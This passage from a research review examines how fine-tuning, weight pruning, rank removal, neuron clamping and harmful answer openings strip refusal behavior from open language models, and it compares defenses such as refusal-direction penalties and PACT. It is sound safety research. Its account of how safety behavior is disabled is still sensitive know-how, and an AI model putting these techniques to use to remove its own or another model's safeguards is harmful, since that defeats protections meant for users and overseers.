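Harmful training data has larger effects. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples and tracked a small subspace of refusal directions. As training went on, harmful requests activated the original subspace less and less, while harmful compliance rose, reaching 69% to 75% with low-rank adapters. When they measured the subspace again in the fine-tuned model, it had moved. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, reports that representations related to harmfulness rotated by an average of 54.4° after harmful fine-tuning. Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from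 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07.

#### Harmless data and a drifting direction

Du, Fan and colleagues provide the evidence closest to an ordinary customer's experience in *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025). They trained rank-8 adapters for three models on a harmless mixture of reasoning problems and Alpaca conversations, and recalculated the refusal direction as training progressed. The direction turned away from its original position in every model. The largest shift came during the first of ten passes through the data, and drift was consistently strong in the layers near the output.

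To find out whether the drift caused the loss of refusals, they repeated the training with a penalty on any change in how far the activations on the training examples extended along the original direction. The best version without extra safety data applied a strong penalty early in training and none afterward.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | After ordinary training | After training with the penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, with penalty |
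|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 61.2% | 20.5% | 66.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 76.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9% | 69.1% | 33.5% | 75.0% | 75.6% |

This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause and harmful compliance fell by about half or more. Task accuracy did not suffer, so the penalty didn't work simply by preventing the models from learning. Asif and Amiri's defense also discourages changes in the refusal subspace, and it kept Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 2% or less after the ten harmful examples. But the model scored 67% on GSM8K, against 76% with an ordinary adapter, so some of the protection may come from learning less.

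The rates in the table are high partly because Du and colleagues counted answers without stock refusal phrases and used jailbreaks in four of their six test sets. On plain harmful requests from one standard set, a GPT-4 judge's average harmfulness score for Llama 2 rose only from 1.03 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. With one jailbreak template, it rose from 1.01 to 4.29. Someone who simply asked for something harmful would therefore have met far more resistance than one would expect from the 61.2% rate.

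Even with the penalty, all three models ended well above their starting points. The penalty may not have stopped all of the drift, or harmless fine-tuning may also weaken refusals in other ways. Applying an equally strong penalty along a random direction would help show how much of the benefit is specific to the refusal direction.

Du and colleagues offer a reason why harmless data could do this. Both sides of the refusal direction determine where it points, but harmless training examples lie mostly on one side, so training on them does little to keep the model's activations on harmful requests from shifting. Adding 1,000 safety examples reduced the drift further and, combined with the early penalty, lowered harmful compliance to between 9.2% and 17.6%. Their explanation doesn't yet account for why some sets of harmless examples do much more damage than others.

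#### Refusals that fail while the signal survives

Fine-tuning can also remove refusals without erasing the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell the two apart in six chat models. They then applied the same probe after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had removed nearly all refusals. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, the probe still scored the harmful one higher 75% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

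Harmful requests still scored differently from harmless ones, but both groups' scores had shifted relative to the cutoff that separated them in the original models. In 49 of 72 tests, that cutoff now had an accuracy of 60% or less, little or no better than chance. A later part of the model that relied on a similar cutoff would no longer respond correctly.

The probe may detect the model's knowledge of harm rather than its tendency to refuse. Lee and colleagues found that base models, which had no safety training, separated the same requests almost as well as their chat versions.

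Guo and colleagues studied refusal more directly by translating a model's activations at each layer into scores for possible next words, before and after fine-tuning it on 100 Alpaca examples. The model had already been trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples. Before fine-tuning, the scores for words that begin a refusal rose through the late layers and overtook those for words that begin a compliant answer. Afterward, the refusal scores still rose, but the compliance scores rose earlier and higher, and stayed ahead.

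In this model, the refusal signal was still present but a stronger one overrode it, whereas erasing the refusal direction removes the signal. Guo and colleagues changed all of the model's weights, so low-rank adapters might not produce the same pattern.

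## The view that safety rests on a small share of the weights

The refusal direction describes a model's activations rather than the weights that fine-tuning changes. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights that refusals depend on in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models. Removing less than 3% of a model's weights disabled most refusals. They suggested that this sparseness may explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals so easily.

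Later work on newer models mostly supports the finding that removing a small share of a model's weights is enough to disable its safety behavior. The finding is weaker as an explanation of why small low-rank updates have the same effect, because removing part of a model is very different from training it.

### Scoring individual weights

To refuse a request for steps to commit fraud, a model has to parse the request, identify fraud as a crime, and write a grammatical reply. It also uses many of the same weights to answer harmless requests. Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that matter for refusals and little else.

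They started with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal that the model had written. For every weight, they estimated how much the probability of the refusal would change if they set that weight to zero. Testing billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so they used a shortcut from calculus. One calculation gives the rate at which a tiny change in each weight alters the (log) probability of the refusal, and multiplying the rate by the weight estimates the effect of removing it:

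```
importance = | weight × rate of change |
```

A weight of 0.5 with a rate of 0.04 scores 0.02, while a weight of 0.1 with a rate of 0.9 scores 0.09, so the smaller weight matters more here. The researchers averaged these scores over many refusals, then repeated the process with ordinary instructions and answers to score each weight's importance to general ability.

They then took the weights that scored highest for refusals, excluded any that also scored highest for ordinary answers, and set only the remaining ones to zero.

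The paper calls these weights "neurons", but each one is a single entry in a weight matrix. Elsewhere, a neuron usually means a hidden unit in an MLP, and in Llama-2-7B each hidden unit has 12,288 weights. Later papers often mix the two meanings. For example, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which tries to spread refusals over more of a model, cites Wei and colleagues among works showing that removing 1% to 5% of neurons badly weakens safety.

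### Scoring ranks

In the second analysis, Wei and colleagues looked for directions in each matrix's output. They recorded that output while the model wrote refusals and, separately, while it wrote ordinary answers. For each set of outputs, they used singular value decomposition to list directions in order of how much of the output they account for. They call the part of the matrix that produces output along one of these directions a rank.

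Here they did the subtraction by projection. Suppose refusals rely most on the direction (0.6, 0.8) and ordinary answers on (1, 0). The part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the ordinary one is (0, 0.8), so they would remove only the matrix's output along that part.

The rank analysis says more about low-rank adapters than the 3% figure does, because a change to few weights need not have a low rank:

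```
[ 1  0  0 ]          [ 1  1  1 ]
[ 0  1  0 ]          [ 1  1  1 ]
[ 0  0  1 ]          [ 1  1  1 ]

3 entries, rank 3    9 entries, rank 1
```

Wei and colleagues removed weights from every row of each matrix, so the combined change almost certainly has a high rank, and a small adapter could not copy it. Their removal of ranks, however, is a low-rank update that an adapter could make.

### What happened to Llama 2

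Wei and colleagues tested the edited models on 100 harmful requests and measured compliance by keyword matching. They also tried adding optimized nonsense strings to the requests. The table shows some of their best results. General accuracy is the average score on six tests of reasoning and language understanding.

| Model | Removed | Compliance, plain requests | Compliance, with nonsense strings | General accuracy |
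|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 6% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 92% | 97% | 0.51 |
| 7B | 6 of 4,096 ranks | 71% | 97% | 0.58 |
| 7B | up to 96 of 4,096 ranks | 68% | 99% | 0.59 |
| 13B | 0.53% of weights | 13% | 84% | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 96% | 98% | 0.54 |
| 13B | up to 120 of 5,120 ranks | 41% | 97% | 0.61 |
| 13B | up to 120 of 5,120 ranks, another choice | 91% | 100% | 0.52 |

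The original 7B model complied with none of the plain requests and had an accuracy of 0.58. Three of the six tests have two possible answers and three have four, so guessing would score about 0.38. The fall from 0.58 to 0.51 therefore erased about a third of the model's margin over guessing, which makes "little effect" an understatement. Removing six ranks is the more impressive result, because it eliminated most refusals without changing accuracy.

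Removing fewer weights also did damage, but testing with plain requests would mostly miss it. With 0.53% of its weights removed, the 13B model still refused 87% of plain requests, but the nonsense strings, which had almost always failed on the original model, now worked 84% of the time.

The researchers also checked the scores by removing the weights that scored lowest for refusals. As expected, the 7B model still refused nearly all plain requests, even after losing 55% of its weights.

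#### Removing the top rank without subtracting

Wei and colleagues also removed the one rank most important for refusals from each matrix, without separating it from general ability. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.38, about the level of guessing. Removing the top-scoring weights without this separation lowered accuracy to about 0.35.

The model stopped refusing, but keyword matching counts a broken model's gibberish as compliance. Without the accuracy tests, this rank would have seemed central to the model's safety. It probably mattered for refusals mainly because it mattered for producing any coherent text.

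This is why the subtraction is essential, and why a claim to have found safety-critical weights is unconvincing without a test of general ability. It also shows that refusals aren't the only thing that can depend on one rank, which weakens the argument that safety is fragile because it is sparse.

### One direction, six ranks or a hundred

A finding that refusals occupy a hundred ranks would suggest that the many adapters with a rank of 8 or 16 are too small to remove them. It would also seem to conflict with the work of Arditi and colleagues, who removed refusals with only a rank-one change to each matrix.

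For the 7B model, there is little real conflict. Wei and colleagues set a limit of a hundred ranks on the edits they compared, and removing six ranks worked about as well as removing up to 96. A rank-8 adapter on every matrix can represent the six-rank edit.

The remaining gap between six and one probably comes from how the two groups chose their directions. Arditi and colleagues used the difference of means, which cancels most of what harmful and harmless requests have in common. Wei and colleagues ranked directions separately for each matrix, by how much each direction contributed to the text of refusals. Producing that text also takes grammar and vocabulary, so the ranking mixes these with whatever makes the model refuse, and the later projection may not separate them cleanly. Their count is best read as an upper limit on the number of ranks an edit needs.

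The results are less clear for the 13B model, where removing up to 120 ranks produced at most 41% compliance in the edits that kept accuracy above 0.6. The edit that reached 91% compliance lowered accuracy to 0.52. The rank-removal method seems a likelier cause than refusals using more directions in the larger model, because Arditi and colleagues found a single effective direction in Llama 2 13B too.

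### MLP layers and the failure of probes

For each part of the 7B model, Wei and colleagues measured the overlap between the top 5% of weights for refusals and the top 5% for general ability, dividing the number of weights in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers. The leading directions for refusals and for ordinary answers were also less similar in the MLP layers. Editing those layers can therefore weaken refusals with less harm to the model's other abilities.

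They also tried to find the critical parts with probes. They trained a probe on the output of each of the 7B model's 1,024 attention heads (the separate units within attention modules) to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. About half the probes were more than 95% accurate, and even the worst was 78% accurate. But at any given level of the model's general accuracy, removing the heads with the best probes disabled fewer refusals than removing the separated weights.

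Information about harm appears almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in an attention head doesn't show that refusals depend on that head. The probes also covered only attention, where refusals and general ability overlap most.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) suggests that attention and MLP layers differ because MLPs process each token position separately. An MLP neuron therefore can't find the harmful part of a request by itself and has to build on signals that attention has already gathered. On this account, attention heads detect harm, and MLP neurons strengthen the signal and turn it into a refusal.

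### Safety neurons in newer models

Other researchers have looked for whole neurons that control refusals. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tests chosen neurons in a model that lacks the final stage of safety training by replacing their activations, at each token the model generates, with those from a safer version of the same model. If the answers become safe, those neurons are enough to produce the difference in safety between the two versions. About 5% of MLP neurons accounted for over 90% of the safety behavior, according to the summary in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026). That paper also cites NeuroStrike, in which removing under 0.6% of the neurons in selected layers gave an average attack success rate of 76.9% across more than 20 open models.

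Kazemi and colleagues studied seven Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and in each found a single hidden unit that could suppress refusals when they held its activation at a fixed value. Average compliance on 100 harmful requests reached 91.7%, against 93.1% when they erased the refusal direction, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 8.8 points. A gentler version that adjusted to each prompt lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 points and still reached 90.4% compliance.

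The single-neuron result does not show that all of a 70-billion-parameter model's safety depends on one neuron, because the researchers did more than switch the neuron off. In Qwen3-32B, the chosen neuron's activation averages about 9 on harmful requests and close to 0 on harmless ones. The researchers forced it to a negative value nearly nine times the size of its average on harmful requests. Their search for the best value started at zero, but zero was not the best value for any of the seven models.

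Each hidden unit adds to the activations along one fixed direction. Forcing a unit to an extreme value moves the activations far along that direction, much as the refusal-direction experiments do by a different method. The result shows that changing one unit is enough to suppress refusals, but not whether refusals normally depend on that unit. In Qwen3-14B, each of three different units was enough on its own.

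*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) studies ten models that process both images and text. It replaces each candidate safety neuron's activation with an average value, because setting it to zero can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to safety. It compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons, then repeats the search to find backup neurons that take over when the first ones fail. If such backups exist, removing one neuron at a time will understate how much of the model supports refusals.

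### Attention heads

The evidence on attention heads conflicts, but two papers support this view. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) scores heads by disabling them. Disabling just one raised the rate of harmful answers 16-fold, as Li, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) also finds that masking a small group of heads can bypass refusals.

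*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that zeroing up to 20 of the supposed safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models, out of 39 in Mistral, 49 in Llama 3 and 50 in Gemma. But when a few specially chosen tokens added to the prompt drew the attention of such heads away from the safety-related text, Mistral gave harmful answers to 36% of requests and Llama 3 to 30%.

These studies used different methods to choose and disable heads, which may explain much of the disagreement. In the last result, the model still worked without the heads but failed when they passed on the wrong information, so altering a part can be dangerous even when removing it is harmless.

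### Transplanting layers

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safe model into a version without the extra safety training, whereas the usual experiment removes weights from the safe model. Their main pair was RealSafe-R1-7B and the reasoning model it came from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful requests that RealSafe refused and DeepSeek answered, so copying all the weights would produce a model that refused all 100.

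Copying every MLP matrix restored 61 refusals, and copying every attention matrix restored 8. These models have roughly seven times as many weights in their MLP matrices as in their attention matrices, so the two did about equally well per weight, and the higher count is weak evidence that the MLP layers are especially important. Copying the MLP matrices also made the hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests, so it restored excessive caution as well as useful caution.

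The researchers then copied MLP matrices four layers at a time. The best single group, layers 8 to 11, restored only 13 refusals. Passing 50 required four of the seven groups. Six groups gave 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced the total to 61. In a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, no single group restored more than 2 of 30 refusals on any test.

Refusals therefore look sparse when researchers remove weights and much more spread out when they transplant them. These findings are compatible because removing a few necessary weights can stop a behavior even if producing it takes many more. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They removed a tiny set of weights that a model needs to write harmful answers, and noted that those weights were necessary but not sufficient, since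 a model with only those weights would collapse.

### Do different searches find the same weights?

If refusals depend on a particular small set of weights, searches using different samples of harmful requests should find the same set. Li and colleagues tested this with ten samples on models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. They used the scores of Wei and colleagues and a separate method for finding safety neurons. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights or neurons that all ten searches found by the number that at least one found.

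The result ranged from 0.28 to 0.72, and fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 after they subtracted the parts important to general ability. Under Wei and colleagues' scores, samples about similar kinds of harm also tended to give more similar sets, which suggests that the scores partly reflect the subject of the requests. A method for finding safety layers did worse. Its first stage consistently found middle layers where models begin to separate harmful from harmless requests, but Li and colleagues could not reproduce the second stage, which is meant to identify exactly which layers matter.

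They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region. That seems right, although requiring all ten searches to agree is a strict test, and ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights in common. There may be a core set of safety weights that the searches share, without a clear boundary between it and the other weights.

Orgad and colleagues found that the core could be far smaller than 3%. With a different score, they got a similar loss of refusals by removing about 2,600 times fewer weights than Wei and colleagues. They report almost no overlap between the two sets of weights, 0.02% in Llama-3.1-8B, but this figure is hard to interpret. If it means shared weights divided by all the weights in either set, a measure they use elsewhere in the paper, then it could be at most about 0.04% because the sets differ so much in size. In that case, 0.02% would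 mean that about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger one.

### From sparse to fragile

The view that refusals depend on a small share of the weights explains well why someone who can edit the weights can remove them. It also helps explain why refusals can be damaged accidentally when developers prune a model, which means removing weights or larger parts so that it runs with less compute. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that when 30% of a model is pruned, protecting the parts that matter for safety can raise refusal rates by up to 50% compared with ordinary pruning. The three models tested came from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families.

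Fine-tuning, however, adjusts many weights slightly to make the training examples more probable, rather than removing any. If only 3% of the weights matter for refusals, and fine-tuning changed all the weights without regard to their role, most of the change would fall on the other 97%. For sparseness to explain why refusals are fragile under fine-tuning, training must also tend to change the critical weights in particular, or refusals must be unusually sensitive to small changes in them.

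Another difficulty for this view is that general ability is at least as fragile as refusal when weights are removed, yet fine-tuning usually damages it much less. Removing one rank from each matrix reduced Llama 2 to guessing, and Orgad and colleagues cite work on "super weights", single weights whose removal can ruin a whole model. One difference is that ordinary training examples still require the model to write sensible text, so training corrects any damage to that ability, but they don't require the model to refuse.

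Fine-tuning can also work around missing or protected weights. After Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that supported harmful answers, fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the model's ability to write them. Fine-tuning may bypass refusals in a similar way, as Wei and colleagues suspected when they found that freezing the critical weights gave little protection.

The location of the damage also gives reason to doubt this view. Guo and colleagues swapped activations between versions of a Llama model from before and after benign fine-tuning. They traced the switch from refusing to complying mainly to the final layer, far from the middle layers that did best in the transplants. The refusal signal also survived in the fine-tuned model, which suggests that the weights producing it did too.

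## The view that safety training changes mainly the first few words of an answer

In the Llama model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless examples, words that begin a compliant answer had become more likely than words that begin a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes mainly a model's first few output tokens and leaves later ones much as pretraining left them. They call this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, fine-tuning has to undo only a small change to remove safety behavior.

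### Stock openings

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". To test how much such openings matter, Qi and colleagues had the two base models continue answers that already began with a refusal phrase. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no inserted phrase, 14.4% after "I apologize", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same phrase reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%.

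People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to give the instructions they were asked for, and base models learn that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore produce a whole refusal by making its opening likely. Even tiny differences in the opening can change the rest of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model reasoned about a request and identified it as unsafe after one form of "Okay". After another form, which differed only in punctuation and spacing, it immediately gave instructions.

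When Qi and colleagues started the Llama chat model's answers with harmful text, its harmful compliance rate rose from close to zero to 42.1% with five tokens of it and 57.0% with forty. Safety training still had some effect after forty tokens, or the rate would have been higher.

A model may internally represent an answer as harmful even while continuing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this signal becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, but only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. The signal remains unclear in activations at the answer's own tokens.

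### Comparing two models token by token

Qi and colleagues measured the depth of safety training with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the chat model gives each possible next token *w* the probability *P*(*w*) and the base model gives it *Q*(*w*), then

```
KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all tokens w of  P(w) × log( P(w) / Q(w) )
```

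The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of an answer, "I" and "Sure". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × log(4.5) + 0.1 × log(0.125), or about 1.15. At a later position where the chat model gives two tokens 0.5 each and the base model gives them 0.45 and 0.55, the divergence is only 0.005.

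The researchers fed the base and chat models the same harmful requests and harmful answers, one token at a time, and calculated the divergence between their predictions at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

Part of this decline could be unrelated to safety training, since any two competent models may agree more as the preceding text narrows down what comes next. But the decline isn't inevitable, because the divergence stayed much higher deep into the answer when Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on answers that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal.

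### Six training steps

Fine-tuning changes the weights to lower a loss. For each token of a training example, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient describes how fast and in which direction the loss changes as the weights change, so a token with a larger gradient has more effect on the weights.

If a harmful training answer begins with "Sure", a chat model might give that word a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.9, and a typical later word a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.22. The gradient on each word's logit, the score the model converts into a probability, has magnitude 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's probability. This is 0.999 for the first word and 0.2 for the later one, so the first word dominates the update.

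When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, loss and gradient were largest at the first few tokens of the answer, and the model's predictions for those tokens moved furthest from the original model's. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Making a harmful answer's opening more likely can make the whole answer much more likely, because the probability of the answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the product is 0.0009. Raising only the first to 0.9 raises the product to 0.81.

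#### Harmless examples and unfamiliar openings

Harmless data can also produce large gradients at the first tokens. The Llama chat model often opens ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many task datasets go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues suspect that training the model out of this habit also changes how it begins refusals. Most of the damage did come early in training. After ten steps on dialogue summaries, the model complied with 22.1% of harmful requests, and after more than 600 steps, with only 25.5%. For database queries, the figures were 13.6% and 14.9%.

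This might explain why some harmless examples do more damage than others, if the more damaging ones have answers that begin with words to which the model assigns low probability. A good test would compare sets of examples that differ only in how their answers begin. The same data hardly affected Gemma, whose rate rose from 1.8% to 2.0% after the summaries and 2.8% after the queries. Llama's rate rose only to 3.3% after school mathematics.

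#### Holding the first five tokens in place

Qi and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, strong for the first five tokens and weak afterward. After training on the harmful examples, Llama's harmful compliance rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. A weak penalty on every token only lowered the rate to 86.2%. A strong penalty on every token lowered it to 0.5%, but a model trained that way on school mathematics solved only 2.1% of the problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. The harmful-data results are good evidence that the opening matters most in that setting.

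The evidence from fine-tuning on harmless data is weaker. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the rate was 3.2% with the penalty on the first five tokens and only slightly higher, 3.9%, with the weak penalty on every token. The weak penalty may also have acted mostly on the opening, where predictions move furthest, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

### Why a low-rank change could be enough

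Changing the first word of an answer plausibly takes fewer directions than changing the whole answer. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation and that word's vector, so the gap between the scores for "I" and "Sure" depends on a single direction. A rank-1 update that moved the activation far enough along this direction on harmful requests would change the first word from "I" to "Sure", and the model could write the rest of the answer without further changes. If safety training had instead changed predictions throughout the answer, on thousands of subjects, an update might have to reverse many separate changes.

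This link to rank is an inference, because the number of tokens that safety training changes does not determine how many directions are involved. Erasing the one refusal direction affects every token, and a choice at a single position could depend on many directions.

The closest evidence from adapters comes from *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, in which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with rank-8 adapters and tracked the scores of words typical of safe answers at the first four positions of the answer. These scores collapsed rapidly, but the result doesn't show that later positions changed less, because the study didn't track them. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* looked at the first six positions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that, after harmful fine-tuning, the model's layers favored affirmative words and code where the original model's later layers had favored refusals.

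### Why safety training stays near the start

Safety training may change mainly the first few words of an answer because its examples rarely include a harmful opening followed by a refusal. When people write example answers to harmful requests, they refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

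Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. They start from a language model's tendency to continue a text the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. Formally, a base model has this property if, for every training text and every small number ε, there is a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε.

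Suppose safety training teaches the base model a long refusal. Once it has read "I cannot help with", it already expects most of what follows, so there is little left to learn from the later words. The theory puts a limit on how strongly the later predictions respond to a change in the weights:

```
size of gradient  <  C × √(2ε)
```

Here *C* limits how quickly the model's scores can change with its weights. If ε is 0.02, the gradient is at most a fifth of *C*. A training step therefore changes the later predictions only slightly, and the same argument applies to the next step.

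Real models are much less certain than this. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off at around 0.5. With ε at 0.5, the limit is *C*, which is no tighter than the limit for any prediction. Lyu and colleagues say their data support only a soft version of the property. The theorem also requires training steps small enough that the weights can't move far in total, and this alone helps keep later predictions unchanged. The mechanism is believable, but the theorem doesn't prove that it operates in real models.

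*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gave an earlier explanation, that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive a training signal from the whole answer. The examples that switch to a refusal partway through fit the theory of Lyu and colleagues better, because the refusal is unexpected at a late position and training on these examples did change late predictions.

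The same tendency can reverse a refusal that has already begun. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage well into a refusal often makes the rest of the answer harmful, so the weakness is not limited to the first few words.

### Protecting the words of refusal

Wang, Shi and colleagues built a defense, PACT, around particular words rather than positions. They compared Qwen2.5-7B's chat and base versions on harmful requests and picked the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, among them "I", "cannot" and "assistant". Making these tokens more likely in the base model cut its harmful compliance from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised compliance to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens made almost no difference.

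During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of those 50 tokens at every position in the answer. The researchers tested it with rank-8 adapters trained on ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The table shows harmful compliance on HarmBench and accuracy on the fine-tuning task. "First five" refers to the earlier penalty from Qi and colleagues. The news task is sorting articles by topic.

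| Model and task | Before | Ordinary adapter | First five | PACT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, first five | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 7.0% | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 7.0% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 9.5% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 0.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 75.8% |
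| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 0.0% | 86.0% | 42.5% | 14.5% | 75.7% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

The first-five penalty did far worse here than in the 2024 experiments. Limiting changes to the start of an answer may protect newer models less well, but the two sets of experiments also used different data, judges and training methods.

PACT's success only partly supports the view that refusals depend on a few words. On the news task, the rate was 73.0% with a penalty covering the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with one restricted to the 50 tokens. Weighting the most important of these tokens more heavily lowered it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing what the penalty compared the model with. The original model's predictions become less cautious when it reads a harmful training answer, which makes them a poor standard, so PACT mixes in predictions the original model made without seeing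 the request.

When the news data contained no harmful examples, an ordinary adapter raised the HarmBench rate only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was little damage for PACT to prevent. With PACT, the rate was 6.0%.

### Models that reason before answering

Qi and colleagues studied models that answer without writing a chain of thought. A reasoning model writes one before it answers, often hundreds of words long, and can change course along the way. The chain of thought may therefore determine whether the model refuses, long before "Sorry" appears in the answer.

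A reasoning model's chain of thought affects its answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four open models write several chains of thought for each request, then several answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers to the same request did overall.

In one of the models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model would refuse or comply. For one request about identity theft, the model consistently refused when its reasoning began by stating that someone was asking how to do it, and consistently complied when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how". OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b settled on an outcome more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose these requests because different chains of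 thought led to different outcomes, so the requests are not typical.

In a broader set of models, much of the decision to refuse or answer is settled before any visible reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a probe on the activation at the first token of the reasoning in four models. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. But the first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the early signal in these models is in their internal state rather than in the first few words. The probe shows that this state predicts the outcome, but not that it causes it.

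Two other groups disagree about when imitation models of this kind lose their tendency to refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that the refusal signal falls sharply at the first generated token. Starting the Llama version's reasoning with a single safety-related word cut harmful compliance from 37.4% to 4.5%. A trained vector of 4,096 numbers in the same place, half as many as in a rank-1 adapter for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, cut it to 2.2%. The same kind of vector placed before the request didn't help. The improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests and lower scores on some reasoning tests.

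Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that in poorly protected models, including the same Llama version, the refusal signal stayed strong throughout the reasoning and fell suddenly just before the final answer. Cutting the reasoning short made these models refuse more. Better-protected models showed little or no fall. The two studies may conflict because they measured the signal differently, one with directions taken from a related chat model and the other with a probe trained on the ends of answers.

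Longer reasoning does not reliably make models safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120b keep refusing when someone else had written a harmful opening to its answer, but tripled Qwen3-32B's harmful compliance on one test set.

Where safety training changes a model's output seems to depend more on how the model learned to refuse than on how much it writes. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) found that after training meant to make a model reason about safety, KL divergence from the base model was high throughout both the reasoning and the answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request before replying. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that states the decision, and then faded, so there was still a bottleneck, but it came somewhat later.

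Fine-tuning can still undo refusals in a model trained to reason about them. Ri and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on about 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from an outside source, which were supposed to make it safer. The rate at which it complied with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7%.

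## The view that fine-tuning disturbs a sensitive path from recognizing harm to refusing

If refusals depend on one direction, a few percent of the weights, or the opening words of an answer, then someone who wants to remove them needs to change very little. But this should also make refusals hard to remove by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning changes billions of weights for purposes unrelated to refusals, so it should leave refusals almost entirely intact.

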